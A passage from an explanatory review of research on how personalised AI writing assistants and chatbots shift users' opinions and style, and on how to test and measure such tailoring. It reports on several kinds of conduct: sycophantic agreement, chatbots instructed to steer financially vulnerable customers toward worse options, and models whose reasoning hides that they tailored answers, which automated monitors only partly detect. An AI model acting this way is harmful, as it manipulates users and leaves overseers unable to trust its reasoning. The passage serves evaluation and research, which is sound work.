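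About three quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Warnings worked much better in the simulations of sycophantic chatbots described earlier, but the simulated users reasoned perfectly. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might work better if it appeared beside each biased suggestion.

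Nobody yet knows why the attitudes shifted. People may have inferred their views from what they had written, or changed their views to avoid feeling inconsistent. Or the assistant's arguments may have been the ones that came to mind when they took the survey. If the last explanation is right, the effect might fade within days, but neither experiment followed people long enough to find out.

These assistants argued for the same side whatever the writer thought. An assistant that had learned from the teacher's earlier letters would mostly suggest arguments for her own side, which she would probably find harder to notice. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people accepted more suggestions when the assistant argued for their own opinion, and 10 per cent of them thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of people whose opinion it argued against. A personalised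 assistant would be unlikely to move the teacher to the other side, but it might make her letters more one-sided and her opinion firmer, which none of these experiments tested.

### When the assistant writes the whole paragraph

Many people now ask an assistant to write whole passages rather than finish sentences. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects readers. In the main study, 1,501 adults in Britain each rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100. For each proposal, they also noted their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote its own version from the person's rating, notes or finished paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

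People edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and most of the edits were minor. In 63 per cent of cases, they preferred it to the paragraph they had already written themselves, so convenience can't explain the preference. In about half of these cases, they said the AI's version reflected their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without being told that AI had written any of them. The comparison included people's edits and left out AI paragraphs that the writer liked less than their own.

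| How the writer or the text seemed | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their views | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and richer, and more often thought they were native English speakers. All three models changed readers' impressions in broadly the same ways. The average change was about 10 points when the model had only a rating or notes, 6 points when it was instructed to improve the person's full paragraph, and 4.8 points when it was instructed to rewrite that paragraph.

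Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but they measure them against how people came across in their own paragraphs, which may not be how they really are. Someone who finds writing difficult may sound less sure than she feels, and the AI version could be closer to the truth. This defence is weaker when the AI makes people seem more extreme. Asked how acceptable various changes would be, writers gave an average score of 81 to seeming clearer and only 35 to seeming more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that made them seem both.

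The researchers tried several remedies. Warning writers about these effects did not change how often they edited or preferred the AI text. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the added extremity. The researchers also had the model write several versions, predicted how extreme readers would find each one, and chose the version whose predicted extremity was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but people preferred the AI's version in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent. The selected versions also sounded less confident and less clear. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval would therefore tend to make it less likely to produce the more faithful drafts.

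These changes in expression also affect readers. In a game with small sums of real money, 802 readers entrusted an average of 1.56p more, out of 20p, to the supposed writers of AI paragraphs than to those of human ones. In a separate test with 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs shifted opinions 1.41 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. Both effects were largest where the AI had most changed how the writer came across. However, the AI changed weak writing most, so readers in those cases may have been responding to better writing.

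### More extreme or more neutral?

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the British study. The researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. Among those who had it write much of their essay, the share of essays that took neither side was nearly 70 per cent higher. These people had chosen to rely on the model, so they may already have cared less about the question.

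Both results could still be right. In the British study, the model always had the writer's position and could write in support of it. A model that receives only a question has no position to support and may give a balanced answer. If so, an assistant that has information about its user's politics would be more likely to exaggerate her opinions than to understate them, though neither study tested this.

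Abdulhai and colleagues also examined lighter help, using 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after feedback from an expert, and the researchers gave three language models the same essays and feedback. The students' revisions changed the essays slightly and in different directions, while the models' revisions changed them more and all in a similar direction. This happened even when the models were asked only to correct grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the claim to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps".

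### Can people edit their own voice back in?

The people in the British study barely edited, but they were writing for strangers about proposals the researchers picked. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people who had more reason to edit. Participants chose tasks for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. They wrote some texts alone. For others, they listed the details they wanted to include, then edited a model's draft to make it sound like them.

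The researchers measured style with a neural network trained to recognise texts by the same author. Participants' edits moved the drafts away from the model's style and towards their own, and the changes varied from person to person. One person replaced "assistance" with "help", and another added language from a traditional Church of England eulogy. But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to the person's unassisted writing. They were also closer to other participants' edited texts than to that unassisted writing.

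The participants, however, thought their edited texts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft in future than write without AI. The network may have been detecting features that nobody cares about. Participants also did different tasks with and without the model, so the network was comparing vows with apologies, which could have made the edited texts look less like the participants' own writing than they were. Even so, a writer's feeling that a text sounds like her is weak evidence that she would have written it that way.

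A person who is happy with each letter also can't see that everyone else's letters are becoming more like hers, because this *homogenisation* only shows up when someone compares texts by many people. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that readers' impressions of different writers varied less when AI had written the paragraphs. Writers who seemed unconfident in their own words were rated about 18 points more confident with AI, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Part of that difference is probably chance, because people with unusually low scores tend to score higher the second time anyway.

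### Does learning a person's style solve this?

An assistant that writes like its user might avoid giving everyone the same model's prose, but it would first have to learn how the user writes. For each of 400 ordinary authors, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave six models five samples of the person's writing and a summary of what to write next. The models imitated news articles and emails fairly well but did badly with blogs and forum posts, where they fell into a generic tone. Extra samples helped only a little. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well be better at this.

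An assistant that better imitates each user's style would reduce one kind of homogenisation, but it could also make people less careful about which suggestions they accept. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write a proposal and a cover letter with an assistant that suggested one sentence at a time. For half of them, the assistant also had a description of their style, which GPT-4o had produced from a sample of their writing. That half scored 0.43 points higher than the others, out of 7, on feeling that the text was theirs, and took about 5 percentage points more of their text from the AI.

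Zhang and colleagues see this as a success, because the suggestions seemed to extend the writer's own voice. But the writers' sense of authorship increased while their actual authorship decreased. An unfamiliar style is one of the few clues a writer has that an idea came from somewhere else, and personalisation removes that clue. An assistant that has learned the teacher's short, dry sentences can offer her a claim about traffic that she has never considered, and it will sound like something she would say.

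Personalising the content of suggestions can instead reduce people's sense of ownership. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people read two articles with opposing views and then write an argument. For about half of them, the assistant based its suggestions only on the passages they had highlighted. This group highlighted more and read for longer, but then edited less and felt less ownership and autonomy than those whose assistant used the full articles. They seem to have highlighted to give the AI material rather than to understand the articles. The study is small, but both experiments found that people relied more on a personalised assistant, whether or not they felt the result was theirs.

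### When a draft becomes evidence about its reader

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues objected that a system that learns from drafts it helped write is learning partly from its own output, and that the effect could build up from one draft to the next. For example, the teacher's assistant might draft a letter that is slightly more confident than she would have been, and she might send it unchanged. The system would count this as approval and add the letter to its profile of her style. The next draft would start from that profile, and the model would add a little more confidence.

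Writers who leave a draft unedited often like it overall, as the British study found, but they may not like every feature of it. The writers in that study, for example, disliked the added extremity. People may also have no particular reason for accepting a suggestion. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), participants had to justify accepting or rejecting AI suggestions for a piece of writing. When they accepted a suggested interpretation, they most often endorsed it vaguely without giving a specific reason, whereas they most often justified rejections by pointing to a flaw in the interpretation's logic.

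Some systems already have the parts needed for this loop. CIPHER, the method described earlier that learns from edits, keeps using a description of the user when the user leaves a draft unchanged. *GhostWriter* (Yeh, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) presents an editor that analyses the current document, which can include text the AI wrote, after every 100 new characters and updates its description of the writer's style. Users can read and correct the description or stop it from updating, but Yeh and colleagues did not test whether it drifts towards the model's style.

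A simplified example with invented numbers shows what could happen. Say the teacher's own letters score $h = 40$ for confidence, and the model's default style scores $m = 60$. Each draft lands a quarter of the way from her profile to the default. She edits 23 per cent of drafts back to 40 and sends the rest unchanged. Every month, the system replaces her profile, $p$, with the average of the letters she sent:

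$$p_{\text{next}} = 0.23\,h + 0.77\,(0.75\,p + 0.25\,m)$$

Her profile starts at 40, rises to 43.9 after one month and 46.1 after two, and levels off at about 49. By then the drafts score about 52, up from 45 at the start, so the gap between the drafts and her own style has more than doubled, from 5 points to about 12. The profile would stay at 40 if she corrected every draft and would eventually reach 60 if she never corrected any. It would level off above 49 if writing confident letters also made her more confident, because she would then correct the drafts to a score above 40.

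Researchers have tested some of these links, but not the whole loop:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The draft differs from what the person would have written | Tested by Röttger and colleagues and by Baumler and colleagues |
| The person leaves most of it unchanged | Tested by Röttger and colleagues, with nothing at stake for the writers |
| The system treats an unchanged draft as approval | Built into CIPHER; unknown for commercial assistants |
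| The user model picks up the AI's habits | Possible in GhostWriter, but untested |
| Later drafts move further from the person's own style | Untested |
| Writing with the assistant changes the person's views | Tested by Jakesch and colleagues and by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, over one session and with deliberately biased assistants |

The face-judging experiment by Glickman and Sharot is the closest test of a full feedback loop, although their network did not keep learning from the people it influenced. Participants changed their answer only about a third of the time when the network disagreed with them, yet they still picked up its bias. People who overrule an assistant most of the time may therefore still pick up its biases.

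A developer could weaken the loop by building the user model only from text the person wrote without help, as the PROSE method described earlier does. Zhang and colleagues' editor already records which words came from accepted suggestions, so a system could leave those words out. Some influence would remain, because suggestions also affect the topics people write about in their own words. The more the teacher relies on her assistant, the fewer and older the unaided letters it will have to learn from.

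## How can an assistant be tested for tailoring its answers to the user?

The most direct way to test an assistant for tailoring is to ask it the same question with and without information about the user, and compare the answers. This *paired test* works well when the tester controls everything the model reads. It is much harder to run on a product such as ChatGPT, where the company adds its own text and can change the model without notice.

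### The paired test, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the retired teacher's profile makes a model more likely to accept her mistakes.

1. The researcher writes a fixed set of messages in which the user makes a claim, such as that the council has already approved the flats, and labels each claim as true, false or disputed.
2. The model answers every message under four conditions, which differ only in the text placed before the message.
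3. The researcher shuffles the answers, and a person or another model grades them without knowing which condition produced them.
4. For each message, the researcher checks whether adding the profile turned a correction into unwarranted agreement, or the reverse.

| Text before the message | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model would have agreed anyway |
| The teacher's profile | None, as this is the condition under test |
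| Another person's profile | Any profile would have had the same effect |
| Unrelated text of the same length | A longer prompt was enough to change the answer |

The last control matters because Jain and colleagues found that some models became more agreeable even when the added conversations were unrelated to the user. If the teacher's profile comes with an instruction to personalise, the stranger's profile should come with the same instruction.

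SycoDrift, the test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, includes versions of all these controls. It also fixes the earlier conversation in advance. In a live chat, a more agreeable first answer could lead the user to write a different second message, and the two conversations would no longer be comparable. However, a test of single answers can't detect tailoring that builds up as the user and the assistant respond to each other.

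### A worked example

Suppose the researcher compares two answers to each of 1,000 messages, one written with no profile and one with the teacher's. In 110 pairs, adding the profile turns an acceptable answer into unwarranted agreement. In 40 pairs it does the opposite, and in the other 850 the grade stays the same. The profile therefore raises the rate of unwarranted agreement by (110 − 40)/1,000, or 7 percentage points.

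With $b = 110$, $c = 40$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{150-4.9}}{1000} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 4.6 to 9.4 points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise because the assistant tends to agree with some messages whatever is in the user's profile. If the researcher had used a different 1,000 messages for each condition and found agreement rates of 20 and 27 per cent, the standard error would have been 1.9 percentage points. The researcher would then need about two and a half times as many messages to match the precision of the paired test.

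The 40 changes in the other direction may be mostly noise. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put each question to seven chatbot systems five times. When they compared two runs of the same question, one answer was right and the other wrong about 3 per cent of the time through the API, the connection programmers use, and 5 per cent of the time through the chat apps. At those rates, 1,000 messages would produce 30 to 50 changes even if nothing about the user had changed.

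Random changes in an assistant's answers tend to cancel out when the researcher subtracts the number of changes in one direction from the number in the other, but not when a test counts changes in only one direction. Bensal and colleagues counted only switches to the user's wrong answer, so their figures for memory systems can include a few switches that would have happened anyway.

The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 messages are independent. If they came from 50 disputes, each worded 20 ways, the real uncertainty would probably be larger. The researcher should then estimate it by resampling whole disputes rather than single messages.

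### Why the grader needs to know what is true

A grader who only counts agreement can overstate sycophancy, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. Suppose that in 50 of the 110 changes the teacher's claim was true and her profile gave the model good reason to believe it, for example by mentioning that she helped run the council's traffic survey. Unwarranted agreement would then have risen by only 2 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

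Labelling claims as true or false before the test prevents a persuasive answer from influencing the labels. Some claims, such as those about faith or taste, can't be labelled this way. For these, a paired test can show that the answer changed with the user, but not that the change was wrong.

### Behaviour aimed at a few users

An average over typical users can hide a large effect on a few of them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 messages come with profiles of unusually trusting people, and such a profile raises unwarranted agreement by 50 points. If the other 980 show no effect, the average rises by 1 point, which is less than the standard error. Williams and colleagues produced this pattern when they trained a model with 2 per cent gameable users.

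A researcher could easily detect a 50-point effect by testing 200 messages with trusting users, but would have to guess which trait matters. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, the trait that mattered was a liking for red.

An audit of the social network X ran into a similar problem. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts, each controlled by a language model playing one of 14 personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some displayed a different age, gender or location. Averaged over all personas, these details made little difference to what X's feed showed. Within single personas they sometimes did make a difference, but in opposite directions for different personas. About twice as many of these effects were statistically significant as would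 be expected by chance.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* tests for targeting with pairs of messages that differ by one sentence. A customer asks a company's chatbot for advice and adds either "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or that money is not an issue. The researchers first recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then told it to promote the other. In one example, an airline's assistant recommended a $420 refund every time before the instruction. Afterward, it told a customer with little money to take a $150 voucher, citing the customer's tight budget.

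Across nine open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), the instruction increased this kind of exploitation by 10.4 points more for a customer with money trouble than for the other customer, and by 6.7 points more for a customer with anxiety. For customers who said they didn't understand the subject, the increase was 3.4 points less than for the other customer, so a test that used only those customers would have found no targeting of vulnerable people.

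Exploitation was harder to recognise without the matched message. Classifiers trained for the task identified it from the reply alone with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Language models without this training averaged at most 62 per cent. The trained classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this *chain of thought* always showed when a model was tailoring its answer, a reader could detect tailoring without a paired test.

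Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models…*, tested whether models tailor their answers to the user with FACE-Eval, a set of 5,100 samples built from 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. One hundred samples were controls, and the other 5,000 included a cue to the user's preference. The preferences concerned politics, ethics, equality, trust in authority and level of expertise. Each scenario appeared with cues to both sides of one of these preferences.

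The cues varied in two ways. Some stated the preference in a short summary, while others were raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The cues also appeared either in the user's message or, with identical wording, in a tool result, as if the assistant had just looked them up. Fifteen open-weight models, with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, each answered every sample three times.

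One language model judged the reasoning without seeing the answer, and judged the answer separately without the reasoning. From these judgments, Gema and colleagues calculated three rates:

- The *cue-following rate* is the share of answers that match the user's preference.
- The *verbalised commitment rate* is the share of those matching answers whose reasoning states a decision to tailor the response. Just mentioning the preference doesn't count.
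- *Unverbalised adoption* is the share of all answers that match the preference without any such statement.

These are related by a simple formula:

$$\text{unverbalised adoption} = \text{cue-following rate} \times (1 - \text{verbalised commitment rate})$$

Suppose a model gives the teacher 200 answers about the flats. If 100 of them match her view, the cue-following rate is 50 per cent. If the model states a decision to suit her in its reasoning for 60 of those 100, the verbalised commitment rate is 60 per cent. The other 40 match her view without a stated decision, so unverbalised adoption is 20 per cent of all 200 answers, and someone reading only the reasoning would miss these cases.

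In all 15 models, stated decisions to tailor the answer were less common when the preference had to be inferred than when the cue stated it outright. They were also less common when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 points. Unverbalised adoption, where the answer follows the preference without a stated decision to do so, was 3 to 21 points more common with tool results in every model. It was also more common with inferred preferences in 28 of 30 comparisons.

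This is a problem for monitoring personalised assistants, because many of them infer what the user wants from notes, emails or past chats that they retrieve.

The experiment doesn't establish why the reasoning is least informative in these cases. Inferred preferences are somewhat harder to read, but this explains only part of the difference. When Gema and colleagues compared cues that models had rated as equally clear, a gap of 13 to 14 points remained between stated and inferred preferences. Training may have taught models to discuss what a user says but to treat tool results as background. Models may also be able to tailor a simple answer without writing out any reasoning, in which case the written reasoning is an optional report and not a step in producing the answer.

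Coincidence could also explain some of the gap, since an answer can match the user's preference without any tailoring for the model to report. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only answers that took a stance in scenarios where the same model took none without a cue. But answers matched the preference 58 per cent of the time when the user's message stated it, and only 43 per cent when the model had to infer it from a tool result. If models used the preference less in the second case, coincidences would make up more of the matches, and a smaller share of matches would come with a stated decision to tailor the answer.

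Instructions didn't reliably help. The researchers told models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between user messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unverbalised adoption rose for user messages. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by 7 points at most. More reasoning reduced unverbalised adoption in OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, but not consistently in the others.

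### What automated monitors detected

A monitor might still notice tailoring from the answer itself. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts from eight of the models and score how far each answer was tailored to a preference. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen answer that followed a preference than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. GPT-5.6-Luna got between 0.71 and 0.73, depending on how the models received the cue.

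Access to the reasoning raised the monitor's score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. It raised the score of a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, by 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. Both monitors did worse where the assistant more often followed the cue without saying so.

The monitors judged each transcript on its own, without seeing the same model's answer when the cue was absent. If an answer about the flats omits the housing shortage, a monitor can't tell whether the model omits it for everyone or only for this user. A paired test can distinguish the two by comparing the model's answers with and without the cue.

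These results come from single answers in which the researchers had already filled in the tool's result. An assistant that chooses its own searches over many steps might reveal more of its tailoring, or less. The counts also depend on the judge, since a second judge found more stated decisions in every model, but the main patterns were the same.

### Testing a product from outside

Outsiders can run paired tests through the API, but the model may behave differently there than in the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared the two for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with the apps' memory and other personalisation settings turned off. On average, accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API. In one test of sycophancy, they gave the model two versions of a dispute, with the blame reversed, and counted how often it sided with the person asking in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28 points more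 often in the app. Adding approximate copies of the apps' hidden instructions to the API hardly changed the average gap.

A researcher who compared a personalised app with the bare API could mistake any difference for an effect of personalisation. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the API suggested Tesla 93 per cent of the time, while the participants' accounts did so 35 per cent of the time. Personalisation probably caused much of this difference, but other features of the app may have contributed. To separate the two effects, each person would have to ask the question in the same app with personalisation on and again with it off.

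Silent updates cause a similar problem when tests are run at different times. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how chatbots respond to delusional or conspiratorial users. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT‑5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October, the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same. That comparison covers only 14 conversation openers, but the change was large. If the teacher's assistant became more agreeable between January and June, an update could be the reason. Tests should run all conditions at the same time, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues did by sending each question to the app and the API within seconds.

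Live memories are harder still to control. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so they could not test memory. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested it in *FORGETMENOT*, using accounts for invented people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They gave each person unusual details, so an assistant that later produced one had almost certainly stored it. On average, the memories visible to users contained about 20 per cent fewer personal details than the assistants had stored. Copying someone's visible memories into an API test would therefore leave out some of what the assistant has stored about them. Deleting the memories doesn't guarantee a clean comparison either, since all five assistants revealed some details after deletion.

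Real users can also donate their histories, as they did for Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT memories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) could include a record of which answers they had rated, so researchers could check whether later answers came to resemble the ones a person liked. But a donated history doesn't show how the same assistant would have answered a stranger. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes that donated transcripts from companion chatbots also lack the settings behind the conversation, and that people choose what to share.

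If a company used a separate reward model for each customer, outsiders could not remove it or swap it for another customer's. At best, they could open many pairs of accounts, hold the same conversations in both accounts of each pair, and rate agreeable answers up in one and down in the other. None of these chatbot audits did this. One pair would not be enough, however many questions were asked, because a company may assign accounts to different versions of a model, and a difference between two accounts could come from the version instead of the ratings. Terms of service may also forbid the automation that such a test requires. The company could have the assistant answer the same question twice, once with the teacher's user model and once without it.

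## How can a change in the user be measured and traced to the assistant?

To trace a change in a user's beliefs to an assistant, researchers need to estimate how those beliefs would have changed without it. In a paired test, they can ask a model the same question twice because it starts afresh each time, but they can't observe the same person over the same months both with and without an assistant. They have to compare the user with other people, which is difficult because people change their minds even without an assistant and choose how to use one.

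### Three randomised groups

Suppose researchers ask people in the teacher's town to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that the flats will harm the town. They then randomly assign each person to a personalised assistant, the same assistant without any information about the user, or no assistant. Three months later, they ask the same question again.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
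|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised assistant | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Generic assistant | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| No assistant | 50 | 52 | +2 |

People with no assistant also moved by 2 points, perhaps because of the public meeting in April, so the personalised assistant caused 6 points (58 − 52) of the 8-point rise. The generic assistant had an effect of 3 points, so personalisation added the other 3.

The researchers might have credited personalisation with all 6 points if they had not included a group with a generic assistant. They also needed the group with no assistant to find out whether a generic assistant had any effect, because comparing the other two groups would only have shown that personalisation added 3 points.

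Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an assistant differ from those who don't. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research in which people who talked to a chatbot for longer were lonelier and socialised less. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have talked to it more. In experiments on emotional support, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human, then assigned them a partner at random. People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had said they would prefer the AI. A survey limited to people who had sought out an AI would therefore have given too favourable a picture of its support.

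Researchers can't make people use an assistant every day, or stop the control group from opening one. The safest analysis compares people by the group they were originally assigned to, whether or not they used an assistant. Suppose 80 per cent of the personalised group use their assistant, and 20 per cent of the no-assistant group find a similar one. The 6-point difference then reflects a 60-percentage-point difference in use. If being in a group affects beliefs only through use, the effect on people who use the assistant because of the study is 6/0.6, or 10 points.

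The timing of the second survey also matters. According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking with a language model temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a more personal focus. A survey straight after the conversation would record that shift, but one a month later might not.

### Changing sides, reinforcement and weakening

A group's average can stay the same while its members change, as in Batista and Griffiths's model of sycophancy. If half the personalised group move from 30 to 20 and the other half from 70 to 80, the average remains 50 even though everyone has become more extreme. Researchers therefore need to measure individual changes too.

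Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, offer two measures. They asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's reply. Subtracting 50 from each answer gives $x_i$ before the reply and $x_p$ after it. The sign shows which side the person is on, and the size shows how strongly they hold the belief. A *belief switch* occurs when the sign changes. The other measure is

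$$\text{belief shift} = a\,(x_p - x_i)$$

where $a$ is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Suppose the teacher's agreement that the flats will harm the town falls from 80 to 65 after her assistant argues against the claim. Her belief goes from 30 to 15, so the shift is −1 × (15 − 30), or 15 points towards the assistant. She has not changed sides.

Wu and colleagues sorted the responses into five categories:

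| Category | What the person did | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Moved to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement | Was already on the AI's side and became surer | 28.7% |
| Weakening | Stayed on the other side but became less sure | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | Gave the same answer | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

Reinforcement and weakening together made up almost 38 per cent of responses, and a study that counted only changes of side would have missed all of them.

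Some of the deviation came from people misunderstanding which side the AI was on, which happened about 10 per cent of the time. When Wu and colleagues used the side that people thought the AI had taken, deviation fell to 12.2 per cent. Much of the rest may be noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Part of the reinforcement may be noise too, since random changes would also move some people towards the AI. The experiment had no group that answered twice without reading an AI's reply, so it can't show how much of either was noise.

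The average shift in opinion is more reliable. The AI supported people's initial opinions about half the time and opposed them the other half, so random changes should roughly cancel out. People still moved an average of 10.9 points towards the AI's position. The slider showed people their first answer, so some may have moved because they thought the researchers expected it.

A percentage scale also makes changes near its ends look small. A rise in confidence from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies the odds by about five, from 19:1 to 99:1, while a rise from 50 to 54 per cent multiplies them by only about 1.2. Researchers studying whether assistants reinforce strong beliefs should therefore report changes in odds as well as in percentage points.

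### What self-reports miss

Asking people how much an assistant influenced them is a poor substitute for measuring their beliefs before and after they use it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, people felt more influenced by highly confident replies than by hesitant ones, with average ratings of 61.9 and 56.7 out of 100. The confident replies also shifted beliefs further, but they did not make people significantly more likely to change sides.

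An honest report of a belief can also miss a change in behaviour. The teacher might rate her opposition to the flats at 70 in both January and June, but by June she may have stopped asking a neighbour who supports them for his opinion. Her letters may also have become more one-sided without her noticing. Similarly, participants in the style experiment felt that edited AI drafts sounded like them, although a style measure suggested otherwise.

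Researchers can measure changes in a user by recording whom she asks for advice, which articles she opens and what she writes. For example, Cheng and colleagues counted apologies in letters people wrote after a quarrel. To find out whether the user herself has changed, researchers should have her write without the assistant. Otherwise, a one-sided letter might only show that she accepted the assistant's one-sided draft.

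Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of belief. The teacher may stop writing to the council because she has changed her mind, or because the consultation has closed. A good study would measure both beliefs and behaviour, and compare each across the groups.

### Telling drift from revision

Even if an experiment shows that an assistant changed someone's mind, the change may have been revision, caused by evidence, rather than drift, caused by repeated nudging.

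In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) try to separate belief changes due to new evidence from those due to nudging, using a benchmark of 2,400 simulated conversation histories, each with 10 to 50 sessions. People wrote 40 per cent of the histories and a language model generated the rest. In some sessions the user receives new evidence, and in others the conversation could nudge the user without offering evidence. Human annotators recorded the user's beliefs after each session on scales from −1 to 1.

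The tested model reads a session and estimates the user's beliefs. If its estimate moves by more than 0.15, this counts as an update. The *Evidence Sensitivity Index* is

$$\text{ESI} = \frac{\text{updates in evidence sessions}}{\text{number of evidence sessions}} - \frac{\text{updates in no-evidence sessions}}{\text{number of no-evidence sessions}}$$

A model that updates in 80 of 100 evidence sessions and 20 of 100 no-evidence sessions scores 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A negative score means the model updates more often without evidence than with it. When the models could also retrieve earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small Llama-3 8B 0.19.

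These scores measure how a model's estimate of a user changes, so they help judge whether an assistant's user model responds to the right things. They don't measure whether the model changes anyone's beliefs, because the histories and the users' beliefs were fixed in advance. Myakala and colleagues conclude that current models already reinforce their users' identities, but this benchmark can't establish that.

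A second measure in the paper, the Drift Coherence Score, has a mathematical flaw. It should penalise a model for reporting a change when the user's beliefs stayed the same. But the formula multiplies the reported change by the true change, so if the true change is zero, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score whatever it reports.

Researchers could adapt the Evidence Sensitivity Index to real people by randomly choosing which conversations include new evidence and measuring each person's beliefs before and after. Suppose 40 per cent of people change their beliefs appreciably after conversations with evidence, 15 per cent after conversations without it, and 5 per cent with no conversation. The index would be 0.25, the difference between the first two groups. The 10-point difference between the last two groups would be a better estimate of drift than the full 15 per cent, because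 it excludes changes that would have happened anyway.

This would still treat a one-sided selection of true facts like any other evidence. Researchers would also need to vary the balance and strength of the evidence, then check whether people's beliefs move in the right direction and by a reasonable amount.

### How many people a study needs

Small effects require very large studies. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

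$$n = \frac{2(1.96+1.28)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{21}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect when there is none. The 1.28 sets the study's *power*, its chance of detecting an effect of size $d$, at 90 per cent.

| Effect in standard deviations | Effect in points, if the standard deviation is 20 | People per group |
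|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | About 235 |
| 0.15 | 3 | About 935 |
| 0.05 | 1 | About 8,400 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. In the example with three groups, a study just large enough to detect the 6-point effect of the personalised assistant would need four times as many people to detect the 3 points that personalisation adds. By this formula, the stock-ranking experiment, with 120 people in each group compared, had 90 per cent power only for effects of about 0.42 standard deviations or larger.

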